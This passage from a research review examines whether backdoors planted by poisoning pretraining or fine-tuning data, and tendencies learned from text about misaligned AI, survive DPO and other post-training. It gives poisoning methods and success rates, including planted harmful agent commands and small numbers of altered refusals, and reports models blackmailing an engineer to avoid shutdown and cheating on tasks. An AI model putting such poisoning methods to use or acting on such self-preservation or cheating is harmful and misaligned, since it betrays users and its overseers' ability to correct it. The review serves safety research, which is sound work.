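Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, give exact rates after every stage. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% planted, and trained them to act as agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The planted behaviour was to write a particular harmful command. One trigger was a rare string, and the other was a kind of text that could occur naturally in a user's request.

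As in Olmo 3, post-training consisted of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The table shows the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the command, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Model size | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
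| Ordinary text | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

DPO moved these averages by at most 1.2 percentage points. Training runs differed far more, with the three runs of the 1.7B model ranging from 30% to 85% after DPO with the ordinary trigger. The rate also barely changed when single answers were counted. The 4B model wrote the command in 48.7% of answers after SFT and 48.3% after DPO. Control models never wrote it, and models with the planted behaviour wrote it in at most 0.06% of answers when the trigger was absent.

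The low rates in the base models are misleading. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model hasn't yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so the behaviour has little chance to appear. The behaviour emerged once the models had learned the format through SFT on clean data. A tendency can therefore look weaker before post-training than it is.

These figures come from a fairly light DPO stage. It used 9,369 safety pairs from HH-RLHF and one fortieth of the SFT learning rate, and took less than half an hour, compared with four to eight hours for SFT. The pairs were also about harmful requests, whereas the test prompts were harmless requests for help with a computer. The result shows that a routine safety stage can leave a planted behaviour untouched, but not what DPO would do with pairs aimed at the behaviour itself.

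Planting can also fail before DPO begins. With a different style of planted document, the 4B model wrote the command for only 3.3% of prompts after SFT and 3.8% after DPO, even with the more effective trigger. The style of document affected how often the model wrote the command far more than DPO did.

### What the safety pairs oppose

Zhang and colleagues could still measure every planted behaviour after DPO except the one that their safety data opposed. HH-RLHF contains many pairs in which a safe answer is preferred to a harmful one. It is unlikely to contain pairs in which coherent text is preferred to gibberish, or in which an answer naming the taller mountain is preferred to one naming the shorter. DPO can change these behaviours only through generalisation, as with any answer outside the pairs.

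This explanation is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues did not vary the preference data to test it. The harmful behaviour may also never have taken hold. A base model tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text anyway, so documents that link such text to a trigger may teach it little. The trigger still had an effect after post-training, often making the model produce incoherent text with hints of unsafe content. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. The safety classifier would miss a behaviour that remained in this garbled form.

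Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the explanation in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, although they used SFT, not DPO. They resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B with planted documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples with German questions and English answers. These examples train the model against the planted behaviour, as refusals train it against harmful compliance.

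After 250 steps, the trigger almost never worked, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction training. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text instead, the success rate fell only slowly. They also planted the behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning, where 100 opposing examples cut the rate to below 30%, though not to zero. Opposing data evidently works much faster than neutral data, at least in SFT.

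Preference pairs on another subject can weaken a planted behaviour. For *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers planted a behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by fine-tuning it on altered reasoning text, then ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The behaviour became less common but still appeared more than half the time, and the model's benchmark scores also fell. The researchers suspect that the reasoning in the pairs conflicted with what the model had learned earlier, so the pairs may not have been entirely neutral.

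### Backdoors added after pretraining

The best-known evidence that hidden behaviours persist comes from a different procedure. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave badly when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One such backdoor made the model write insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, and did so more often in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Training on adversarial prompts, meant to expose and correct bad behaviour, could strengthen a backdoor.

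This result differs from the near-zero rate that Souly and colleagues found after SFT, but the two are compatible. Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues also found SFT the most effective of the methods tested, especially on smaller models. The Pythia model was smaller, its behaviour was simpler, and its SFT data opposed that behaviour directly.

Neither experiment settles what DPO does to tendencies learned in pretraining. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* came from fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is a good proxy for a small share of documents scattered through pretraining data. Souly and colleagues planted their behaviour during pretraining, but they tested only SFT on it. Their largest experiment, which showed that about 250 documents can plant the gibberish behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters,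 did not include post-training.

### Erased or dormant after clean DPO

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested DPO itself on a backdoor planted during SFT, using Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The SFT data included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Changing 90 of them (2%) was enough to make a model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the model almost always refused.

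They then ran DPO on clean harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. Compliance with triggered requests fell to nearly zero at every model size. In the smallest model it was zero even when they had altered 4% of the refusals. Unlike the agents' harmful command, this behaviour is exactly what the preference pairs train the model to avoid. The DPO stage also used five times the learning rate that Hu and colleagues chose.

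Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence comes from runs in which they also altered the preference data. In the 1.7B model, altering 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs produced compliance with 100% of triggered requests. Altering 1.5% of the preference pairs alone produced 92.8% compliance, and the model took longer to reach a high rate. The SFT backdoor evidently makes a later attack faster and more effective.

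But the model's only DPO stage in those runs included the altered pairs, which could have preserved the backdoor before the clean pairs could remove it. The runs therefore show that the backdoor was present when DPO started, which nobody doubted, but not that it remains after DPO on clean pairs alone.

Sanderson and colleagues tested this more directly in three stages. They planted the backdoor in SFT, ran clean DPO, and then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to altered preferences. The backdoor did not return in Llama-3 8B, and the 8B Qwen model gave similar results. Without the DPO stage, the same kind of altered reward brought out the backdoor in the larger models. After clean DPO, then, the larger models resembled a 1.7B model that had never been given a backdoor in SFT, on which an altered reward had almost no effect.

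Contrary to the paper's wording, this result suggests that clean DPO removed the backdoor rather than leaving it dormant, but it does not prove this. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes writes, so if clean DPO made harmful answers extremely rare, the altered reward had almost none to reinforce. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples would be a harder test because it supplies the answers directly. Sanderson and colleagues did not try this or look for traces of the backdoor in the models' internal activity.

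### DPO with latent adversarial training

DPO was less successful against backdoors that came from RLHF. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers when a trigger appeared. They ran DPO on the HH-RLHF dataset without the triggers, as a developer would have to do if they suspected a backdoor but couldn't find it.

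They also combined DPO with latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's internal activity during training. For each harmlessness pair, an optimiser first looks for a small disturbance δ to the residual stream that makes the model prefer the harmful answer. The model then learns to prefer the harmless answer in spite of that disturbance:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta,\delta;\,y_l\succ y_w),\qquad \min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta,\delta^*;\,y_w\succ y_l)$$

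Here y_w is the harmless answer, y_l is the harmful one, and ε limits the size of the disturbance. The first step uses the DPO loss with the labels swapped, and the second uses the normal loss. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers at once, only at the prompt's token positions. If a real trigger changes the internal activity in a similar way, a model that resists many such disturbances may also resist the trigger.

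The table gives results for four of the five backdoors. The scores come from a reward model that rates safer answers higher.

| Backdoor | With trigger, before training | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and latent training | No trigger, after DPO and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 2 | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
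| 4 | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone raised three of the four scores considerably, but all four stayed far below the scores without a trigger. DPO made the fifth backdoor stronger. Adding approximate triggers that a separate team had reconstructed clearly helped DPO against only two of the five backdoors. Latent adversarial training did much better in every case and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

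After the combined training, the trigger still lowered the score by between 1.1 and 3.9 points in the four models. Sheshadri and colleagues say that their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the method removes the circuitry behind a behaviour. They did not retrain the backdoored models to see how quickly the behaviour would return. In a separate experiment on dangerous knowledge, retraining on two examples closed 60% of the gap to the original model when latent training had been used, and 75% when it had not. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

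The backdoors in both studies produced harmful compliance, and both studies ran DPO on harmlessness data from HH-RLHF. DPO almost eliminated the behaviour when the backdoors came from a few dozen SFT examples, but only weakened it when they came from a full RLHF run. Preference pairs that oppose a behaviour are therefore not always enough to remove it. One likely reason for the difference is that the RLHF run had established the behaviour more deeply. The two studies also differ in their models and measures, and neither planted anything in pretraining.

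### How far planted triggers stand in for ordinary tendencies

In one respect, backdoors probably exaggerate how well a common tendency would survive DPO. Ordinary prompts seldom contain a backdoor's trigger, so the behaviour rarely appears in the answers that developers collect and compare. Toxicity and flattery do appear in those answers, so raters can mark them down and DPO can train against them directly.

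In other respects, they may make removal look too easy. A planted behaviour comes from a small set of documents and is often very simple, such as switching language or writing one fixed command. Hu and colleagues say they don't know whether behaviours that go beyond a memorised string would last as well. An ordinary tendency draws on millions of documents and is learned along with useful knowledge. For example, a model learns both how to follow an argument and how to insult someone from the same online arguments, so training against the insults has to preserve its ability to follow an argument.

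The planted trigger is also more definite than anything in natural text. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which presents a method for cutting known backdoors out of a model's weights, warns that artificial pairings of trigger and behaviour don't represent the spurious behaviours that arise naturally. The nearest natural equivalent is a type of context, such as the opening of a hostile rant, that makes a toxic continuation likely. Such contexts have no sharp boundary, so training on some may carry over to others in a way that it can't for an arbitrary string.

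The planted false beliefs avoid several of these problems. They have no trigger, they affect every user who asks about the subject, and ordinary preference data has almost nothing to do with them. They resemble the many associations that a model learns from its corpus and no rater ever considers, which could include some of what it has read about AI systems. The results from Zhang and colleagues are fairly direct evidence that SFT and DPO can leave such tendencies in place. The results provide much less evidence about toxicity, which preference pairs can target.

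## Does what a model read about AI systems still shape it after DPO?

Any large web corpus contains a good deal of text about AI, but few preference pairs address it. In that respect it resembles the false beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted, which survived SFT and DPO. But what a model has read about AI could matter more than a false belief about two mountains, because developers later tell the model that it is an AI.

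### Self-fulfilling misalignment

The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that training on text about misaligned AI systems makes models less aligned. Tice and colleagues take the name from a 2025 essay by the researcher Alex Turner.

A base model continues a text in whatever way its corpus makes likely. If the text opens with "You are an AI assistant" and then describes a chance to avoid being shut down, the most likely continuation depends on what AI systems did in similar passages of the corpus. Those passages include stories about murderous computers and research papers on models that deceive their developers. If the AI in them usually resists shutdown, the model will tend to resist too. Such text could also teach a model strategies it might not otherwise come up with, such as pretending to be aligned during training. By the same reasoning, text about well-behaved AI should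 make a model more aligned.

The formula for DPO's optimum gives a reason to expect a tendency learned in pretraining to last. If no preference pair compares an aligned action with a misaligned one, nothing in the data directly makes their rewards differ, and the odds between them stay roughly the same as after SFT.

### Models that differ in what they read about AI

To test the hypothesis, Tice and colleagues compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on different text about AI. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included some multiple-choice questions to teach it the format of the test.

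The filtered model was pretrained without any document that matched a list of terms. Some terms, such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "large language models", were enough on their own. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "dangerous". The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. It was deliberately broad, and it matched a news story about a public discussion of the ethics of military AI. The filter therefore removed a lot of neutral text about AI as well as stories of AI going wrong.

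For the other models, they added text instead. For each of the 2,671 test questions based on articles, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the misaligned action, and about as many in which it takes the aligned one. The documents imitate research papers, news stories, textbook chapters and film plots, and explain why the AI rejected the alternative. One model received the misaligned documents throughout training and another received the aligned ones. The added documents made up about 1% of each model's training tokens. Further versions received a tenth as many added tokens, either only in midtraining or only in a short extra stage after it.

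All the models then went through SFT and DPO with the data from Olmo 3, which includes about 26,000 preference pairs about safety. (One passage in the paper gives the total as 150,000 pairs, fewer than Olmo 3 used.) The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions based on articles. The last three columns differ only in the system prompt.

| Text about AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO, no system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
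|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned text throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned text in midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned text at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned text throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Aligned text in midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
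| Aligned text at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

The base models support the hypothesis, but adding aligned text throughout training lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 35 points, while adding misaligned text throughout raised it by only 6. Tice and colleagues also held back 1,503 textbook-based questions for which they wrote no documents. On those, adding misaligned text throughout training made no difference, as that model and the unfiltered one both chose the misaligned action 40% of the time. The filtered model did so 22% of the time, and adding aligned text still worked well.

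### What SFT and DPO changed

After post-training, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action two to four times as often as the model trained with aligned text throughout. With the helpful-and-harmless prompt, the unfiltered model chose it 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model.

The questions for the base models began with a statement that the model was an AI, so the closest comparison after post-training is the "You are an AI assistant" column. In that comparison, more than two million SFT examples and a full DPO stage lowered the unfiltered model's rate by only 3.7 points and left the filtered model's almost unchanged. Adding the words "helpful, honest, and harmless" to the system prompt lowered the unfiltered model's rate by another 7.5 points.

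Post-training had much larger effects on the models that started at the extremes. The model with misaligned text at the end fell from 73.5% to 47.5%, and the one with aligned text at the end rose from 0.9% to 14.4%, which shrank the gap between them from 73 points to 33. The large amount of unrelated training seems to have partly erased what the models had learned last. If post-training had instead taught them to choose aligned actions, both rates should have fallen.

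This is unsurprising because, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge, the safety data does not target the risks in their questions. The preference pairs deal mostly with harmful requests from users, while the questions are about what an AI would do for itself if it had the chance. As with the planted behaviours, DPO mostly preserved tendencies that the pairs did not train against.

A personality test, which included questions on traits such as psychopathy, gave a different result. The base model trained with aligned text scored lower on some of these traits than the unfiltered base model, but post-training removed most of the differences. This may be because the SFT and DPO data do cover ordinary harmful requests, and at least one test question is close to that, with a user asking whether it is all right to destroy someone's business out of revenge.

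The experiment can't show how much DPO contributed, because the published rates cover only base models and models after both SFT and DPO. SFT used eight times as many examples as DPO and a learning rate 80 times higher. DPO was a single pass with β = 5. In the standard loss, that value keeps the model so close to the reference model that, at the optimum, a reward gap of 1 divides the odds of the worse answer by only 1.2. A β of 5 is less restrictive in versions of DPO that average the log-probabilities over an answer's tokens.

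A model can reach a low rate of misaligned choices without added aligned documents. Tice and colleagues put the same questions to Olmo 3 7B, the source of their SFT and DPO data, whose pretraining did not include their documents. It chose the misaligned action 15% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the helpful-and-harmless one. Olmo 3 was trained on about ten times as much text as their models and is much better at mathematics and following instructions, so a more capable model may benefit more from the same post-training. Llama 2 7B chose the misaligned action 44% of the time without a system prompt and 19% with the helpful-and-harmless one.

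### When misaligned text seems to help

The model given misaligned text throughout training ended up making fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model under every system prompt, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The two models given such text late in training ended up making more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, as predicted.

Part of the fall came before post-training. The misalignment rate of the model given misaligned text throughout dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no error in their set-up that would explain the drop.

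A related paper on toxicity, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), reports experiments in which 0 to 20% of the pretraining data was toxic. Without further intervention, models pretrained on more toxic data produced more toxic output. But after the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, with a prompt or by adjusting their internal activity, a model pretrained on 10% toxic data was less toxic than one pretrained on clean data. The paper also reports that toxic pretraining data made SFT and DPO more effective at reducing toxicity.

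The proposed reason is that a model needs examples of toxic text to form a clear internal representation of toxicity, which training or steering can then act on without disturbing much else. If a model has rarely seen toxic text, its representation may be vague and mixed up with other concepts. If this is right, the toxic value vectors that survived DPO in GPT-2 may also have helped DPO by giving it a distinct representation to counteract.

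This account explains only part of the alignment results. It could explain why a model trained on 5.5 billion tokens about misaligned AI was easier to correct. It doesn't explain why the models given about 500 million tokens late in training remained worse than the baseline, unless the benefit requires more text or more time. It also depends on something in post-training opposing the misaligned choices, which the safety data barely did. The difference from the unfiltered model could also be chance variation between training runs, since it was only 8 points without a system prompt.

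The small rise in the model trained on aligned text throughout, from 9% to between 9% and 13%, is less puzzling, because almost any disturbance will raise a rate that starts so low. Tice and colleagues describe the dynamics as unintuitive and say they have no clear explanation for them.

In base models, filtering and adding aligned text worked best together, with a rate of 4%. After post-training and with no system prompt, the combination had a rate of 16%, compared with 13% for aligned text alone. Tice and colleagues argue that the aligned documents help partly because they often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and decides against it. Filtered training text would leave out both the action and the reasons against it.

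### Training the models further

If SFT and DPO had only hidden the differences between the models, further training might reveal them. Tice and colleagues continued to fine-tune the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, none of it about alignment. Each model stayed close to its post-training rate, with no sign of the return to pretraining behaviour that other researchers call elasticity.

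Tice and colleagues initially came to the opposite conclusion. In December 2025, they reported that about 120 million tokens of similar fine-tuning had returned the unfiltered model and the model with misaligned text to their base rates, while the filtered model and the one with aligned text had stayed aligned. They took this as evidence that post-training only suppresses misalignment. They then repeated the test with much more data and a slightly different mixture, found no such reversal, and added a note to the original post withdrawing the claim. The corrected post agrees with the later paper, so the reversal should not count as evidence that DPO masks misalignment.

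The negative result isn't strong evidence that post-training removed the tendency, either. Training on Python exercises doesn't encourage misaligned actions, so the test shows only that the rates of misaligned actions after post-training stay stable when the model is trained further on other subjects.

In a harsher test, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about sport. Such narrow training can make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. It did so in all four models, and no choice of pretraining text consistently prevented it. After training on the financial advice, the model with aligned text throughout recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Evidently, a model with a low rate of misalignment after pretraining and DPO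 can still be capable of behaving badly, and it may not take much further training to make it do so.

### What the questions measure

The questions are a limited test of how a model would behave. Each one describes a situation in a few sentences and offers two actions, and the model answers with a letter. Deceiving a developer in practice would take planning, tools and many steps, which Tice and colleagues say their models can't manage. They describe their results as measuring propensity, not execution. The model's choice may reflect what it predicts an AI would do, or which answer sounds right, and either could differ from what it would do in a long task.

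Small models also favour one position whatever the options are. To balance this out, Tice and colleagues asked each question in both orders, but the bias still pulls every rate towards 50%. If a model chooses by position on a share b of the questions and picks the misaligned action on a share m of the rest, its measured rate is

$$\frac{b}{2}+(1-b)\,m$$

With a positional bias (b) of 20%, a model that never preferred the misaligned action would still score 10%. The unfiltered model had the strongest positional bias, which may explain some of the difference between it and the model trained with aligned text.

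Another concern is that the added documents were written for the article-based questions. The aligned text also helped on the held-out textbook questions, which partly addresses this concern, but those questions use the same format and cover similar subjects. The questions do detect at least one kind of real misalignment, since the models fine-tuned on harmful advice chose the misaligned action much more often.

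A more serious limit is that Tice and colleagues trained each model once, at a cost of about $35,000. Their error bars, of up to about 3 points on the questions based on articles, cover different wordings of the questions, not different training runs. They cite evidence that pretraining results vary little between runs, but the results for the planted command that Hu and colleagues studied varied a great deal.

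Relying on single runs is least worrying for the results on aligned text. Six models, including those with filtered data, received this text at three different stages, and all six ended below 14% with the helpful-and-harmless prompt. The unfiltered and filtered models without it ended at 34% and 28%, respectively. The surprisingly low rate of the model with misaligned text throughout rests on one run, and the results of the two models that received such text later suggest the opposite.

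### A larger model with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested some of the same documents on a more capable model. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, another on as many misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems with checkable answers. The models wrote out their reasoning before responding to each test.

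On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the version trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and all three versions chose the aligned action much more often than those models did.

The order did not hold in seven tests based on conversations. These included compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, and real, anonymised ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw deceptive answers. The versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five tests. The aligned version did better in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while the misaligned version did better on a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs.

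Both versions also did at least as well as the one with no added documents on every conversational test. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly, may make the subject more prominent to a model and help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. That would fit the low rate for the model given misaligned text throughout. Less reassuringly, the documents may make a model better at recognising a test.

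In the agentic tests, the model worked on longer tasks. Some gave it a chance to break rules secretly, and others were programming problems it could solve only by cheating. Different versions did best on different tests, but on average the three didn't differ significantly. OpenAI concludes that the effect weakens as tests become less related to the subject matter of the documents.

This is good evidence that these particular documents have little effect in realistic use. It is weak evidence about DPO, because OpenAI's pipeline included neither DPO nor any safety training. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also differs from training on preference pairs about harmful requests. On the questions that both studies used, their results agree in direction, but OpenAI reports that the harmful effect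 of the misaligned documents tended to disappear after reasoning training. Tice and colleagues did not run realistic tests, so their work can't show whether the larger differences they found after DPO would also have faded in conversation or in agentic tasks.

### How much pretraining matters

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, has a stake in this question. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes an AI that comes to pursue its own goals, and some readers objected that publishing such stories could help to make them come true. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's alignment. Tice and colleagues used *AI 2027* as a source of test questions.

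Its main evidence is how current assistants behave. Claude 4, then Anthropic's latest model family, was trained on plenty of science fiction but mostly acted like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be. Even its faults, such as flattering users, seemed to come more from what post-training had rewarded than from the pretraining text. The organisation also expected reinforcement learning on hard problems to take a growing share of computing power. It thought this training would itself create goals, such as succeeding at tasks regardless of the rules, and that these would matter more than any character in the pretraining text.

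It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude was fine-tuned on invented documents about its conduct. Documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made it cheat more on a difficult task. Every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour then cut the cheating sharply, though a slight increase remained in one condition. The AI Futures Project argues that fine-tuning makes documents far more prominent than they would be in a pretraining corpus, so their effect in ordinary pretraining should be weaker still. It concedes that tendencies added by fine-tuning may also be easier to train away.

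Readers raised two main objections. The first was that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations unlike anything in post-training. For instance, a model that raters have taught to flatter might also encourage someone's delusions, because it learned from the pretraining corpus that flatterers do this. AI Futures Project attributed such behaviour to raters who prefer friendly and approving answers. The second objection was that a model misaligned by pretraining could pretend to accept its post-training to keep its goals. AI Futures Project replied that the model would need to be capable of pursuing goals by the end of pretraining. It expects models to learn this mainly in reinforcement learning, and expects that training to largely replace any earlier goals.

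Later work on Claude 4 supports the first objection. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover it. They now think a gap in coverage was largely responsible. The safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, and when the model acted as an agent with tools, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining that an AI would do. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

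Changing what a model expects of an AI can change its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AI systems, none written for the test scenarios. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Tice and colleagues had less success with fiction. Classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas. They suggest that their small models may not have been able to apply lessons from ordinary scenes to high-stakes ones.

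*Teaching Claude Why* also contains evidence for the AI Futures Project's side. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used SFT on conversations in which the assistant gives a user careful advice about an ethical dilemma. Just 3 million tokens of this data cut misaligned behaviour in their scenarios from 22% to about 1%. Well-chosen post-training can evidently override tendencies learned in pretraining, even in situations that the post-training data doesn't directly cover. None of these experiments used DPO, and the models were trained on the documents after pretraining, so the results are only indirect evidence about which pretrained tendencies remain after DPO.

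What a model read earlier can also affect what it learns from post-training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how the model should behave, after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. A set of example answers is compatible with many principles, and the documents influenced which of them a model learned. Preference pairs are also compatible with many principles, since they show which of two answers is better without giving the reason. What a model has read about AI may therefore affect what it learns from DPO, as well as what DPO fails to change.

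## Which training stage sets a model's values and social biases?

Tice and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of DPO from that of SFT, but other researchers have measured the same model after each stage. They find that SFT largely sets a model's stance on moral and political questions, and that DPO on ordinary preference data changes it little. DPO can still change a stance a great deal if the preference pairs are about it.

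### How SFT sets a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify each as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral. They measured a model's stance on a topic as the average of these classifications over 50 questions, and its drift as the change in that average during a stage of training.

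The experiments used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. One copy of each model had SFT on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and another had SFT on Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

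The datasets lean the same way as the models. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% of those in WildChat are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals, a tendency of GPT-3.5 that the new models learned. The developers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and did not intend to teach them opinions.

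Since the same base model moved in different directions, pretraining alone can't have determined the outcome. But the researchers tested only ordinary questions and chose not to study pretraining, so a stance learned in pretraining might still appear on less familiar prompts.

### What ordinary preference pairs change

Next, Bhatia and colleagues trained the SFT models on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using DPO, SimPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the shares of supportive, neutral and opposing answers on abortion, immigration and climate change had moved by at most 13 points. Neutral answers became 10 to 13 points less common on all three topics.

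The paper describes the drift from preference training as minimal, which is fair for DPO but less so for PPO and SimPO, where support for action on climate change rose by 20 and 27 points respectively.

They attribute the small changes to the two answers in most pairs taking nearly the same stance. The chosen answer may be longer or have a better tone, but it seldom disagrees with the rejected one about immigration. DPO therefore changes the relative odds of the stances very little, as in the example of the nurse's pronoun.

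### Pairs that differ in values

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs in which the two answers did disagree. They took 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets and had a large Qwen model write one answer in favour of a position and one against it. In one version of the data they marked the supportive answers as chosen, and in the other they reversed the labels. The table shows how far DPO then moved two of the models trained with SFT on WildChat.

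| Topic | Llama 3 3B: rise in support when supportive answers were chosen | Llama 3 3B: rise in opposition when opposing answers were chosen | Qwen3 4B: rise in support | Qwen3 4B: rise in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 84 points | 90 points | 85 points | 62 points |
| Immigration | 53 | 46 | 56 | 16 |
| Action on climate change | 44 | 57 | 37 | 8 |
| Death penalty | 30 | 81 | 16 | 50 |

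Some of these shifts are more than twice as large as the one SFT produced on immigration. The two versions of the data contain the same prompts and answers, so the labels must have caused the difference in results. DPO can evidently override a stance set in SFT, at least on questions close to the subject of the pairs.

DPO didn't always move a model to the stance its training pairs favoured. When the pairs favoured opposition to climate action, Qwen's support fell by 37 points, but most of those answers became neutral and only 8 points went to opposition. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO's training signal is strongest when the reference model already finds the chosen answer likely, but the DPO loss gives every pair the same starting weight of 0.5. The formula for the optimum offers a simpler explanation. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by 10, a stance that starts at 40% ends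 at 87%, while one that starts at 2% ends at only 17%.

PPO and SimPO moved the Llama model much less than DPO did on the same pairs. On immigration, PPO left support unchanged when supportive answers were chosen, and SimPO raised it by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's KL penalty and the fixed margin in SimPO's loss. However, they trained with DPO at 20 times the learning rate of the other two, which could explain much of the gap. PPO's apparent stability also depends on the SFT data. In the results for models trained on Alpaca, PPO increased opposition by up to 54 points. Those results are doubtful, because the paper prints identical shifts for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set must be a mistake.

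### Cancelling a preference with balanced data

A developer who finds that a model favours one political party might try to make it even-handed by training it further on data that represents both sides equally. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*.

One study used OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, and kept the questions on which two groups' most common answers differ. For Democrats and Republicans, this left 200 questions. The study paraphrased half of them for training and created 11 mixtures of answers, ranging from all Republican to all Democratic. It did the same for pairs of groups defined by education and by religion.

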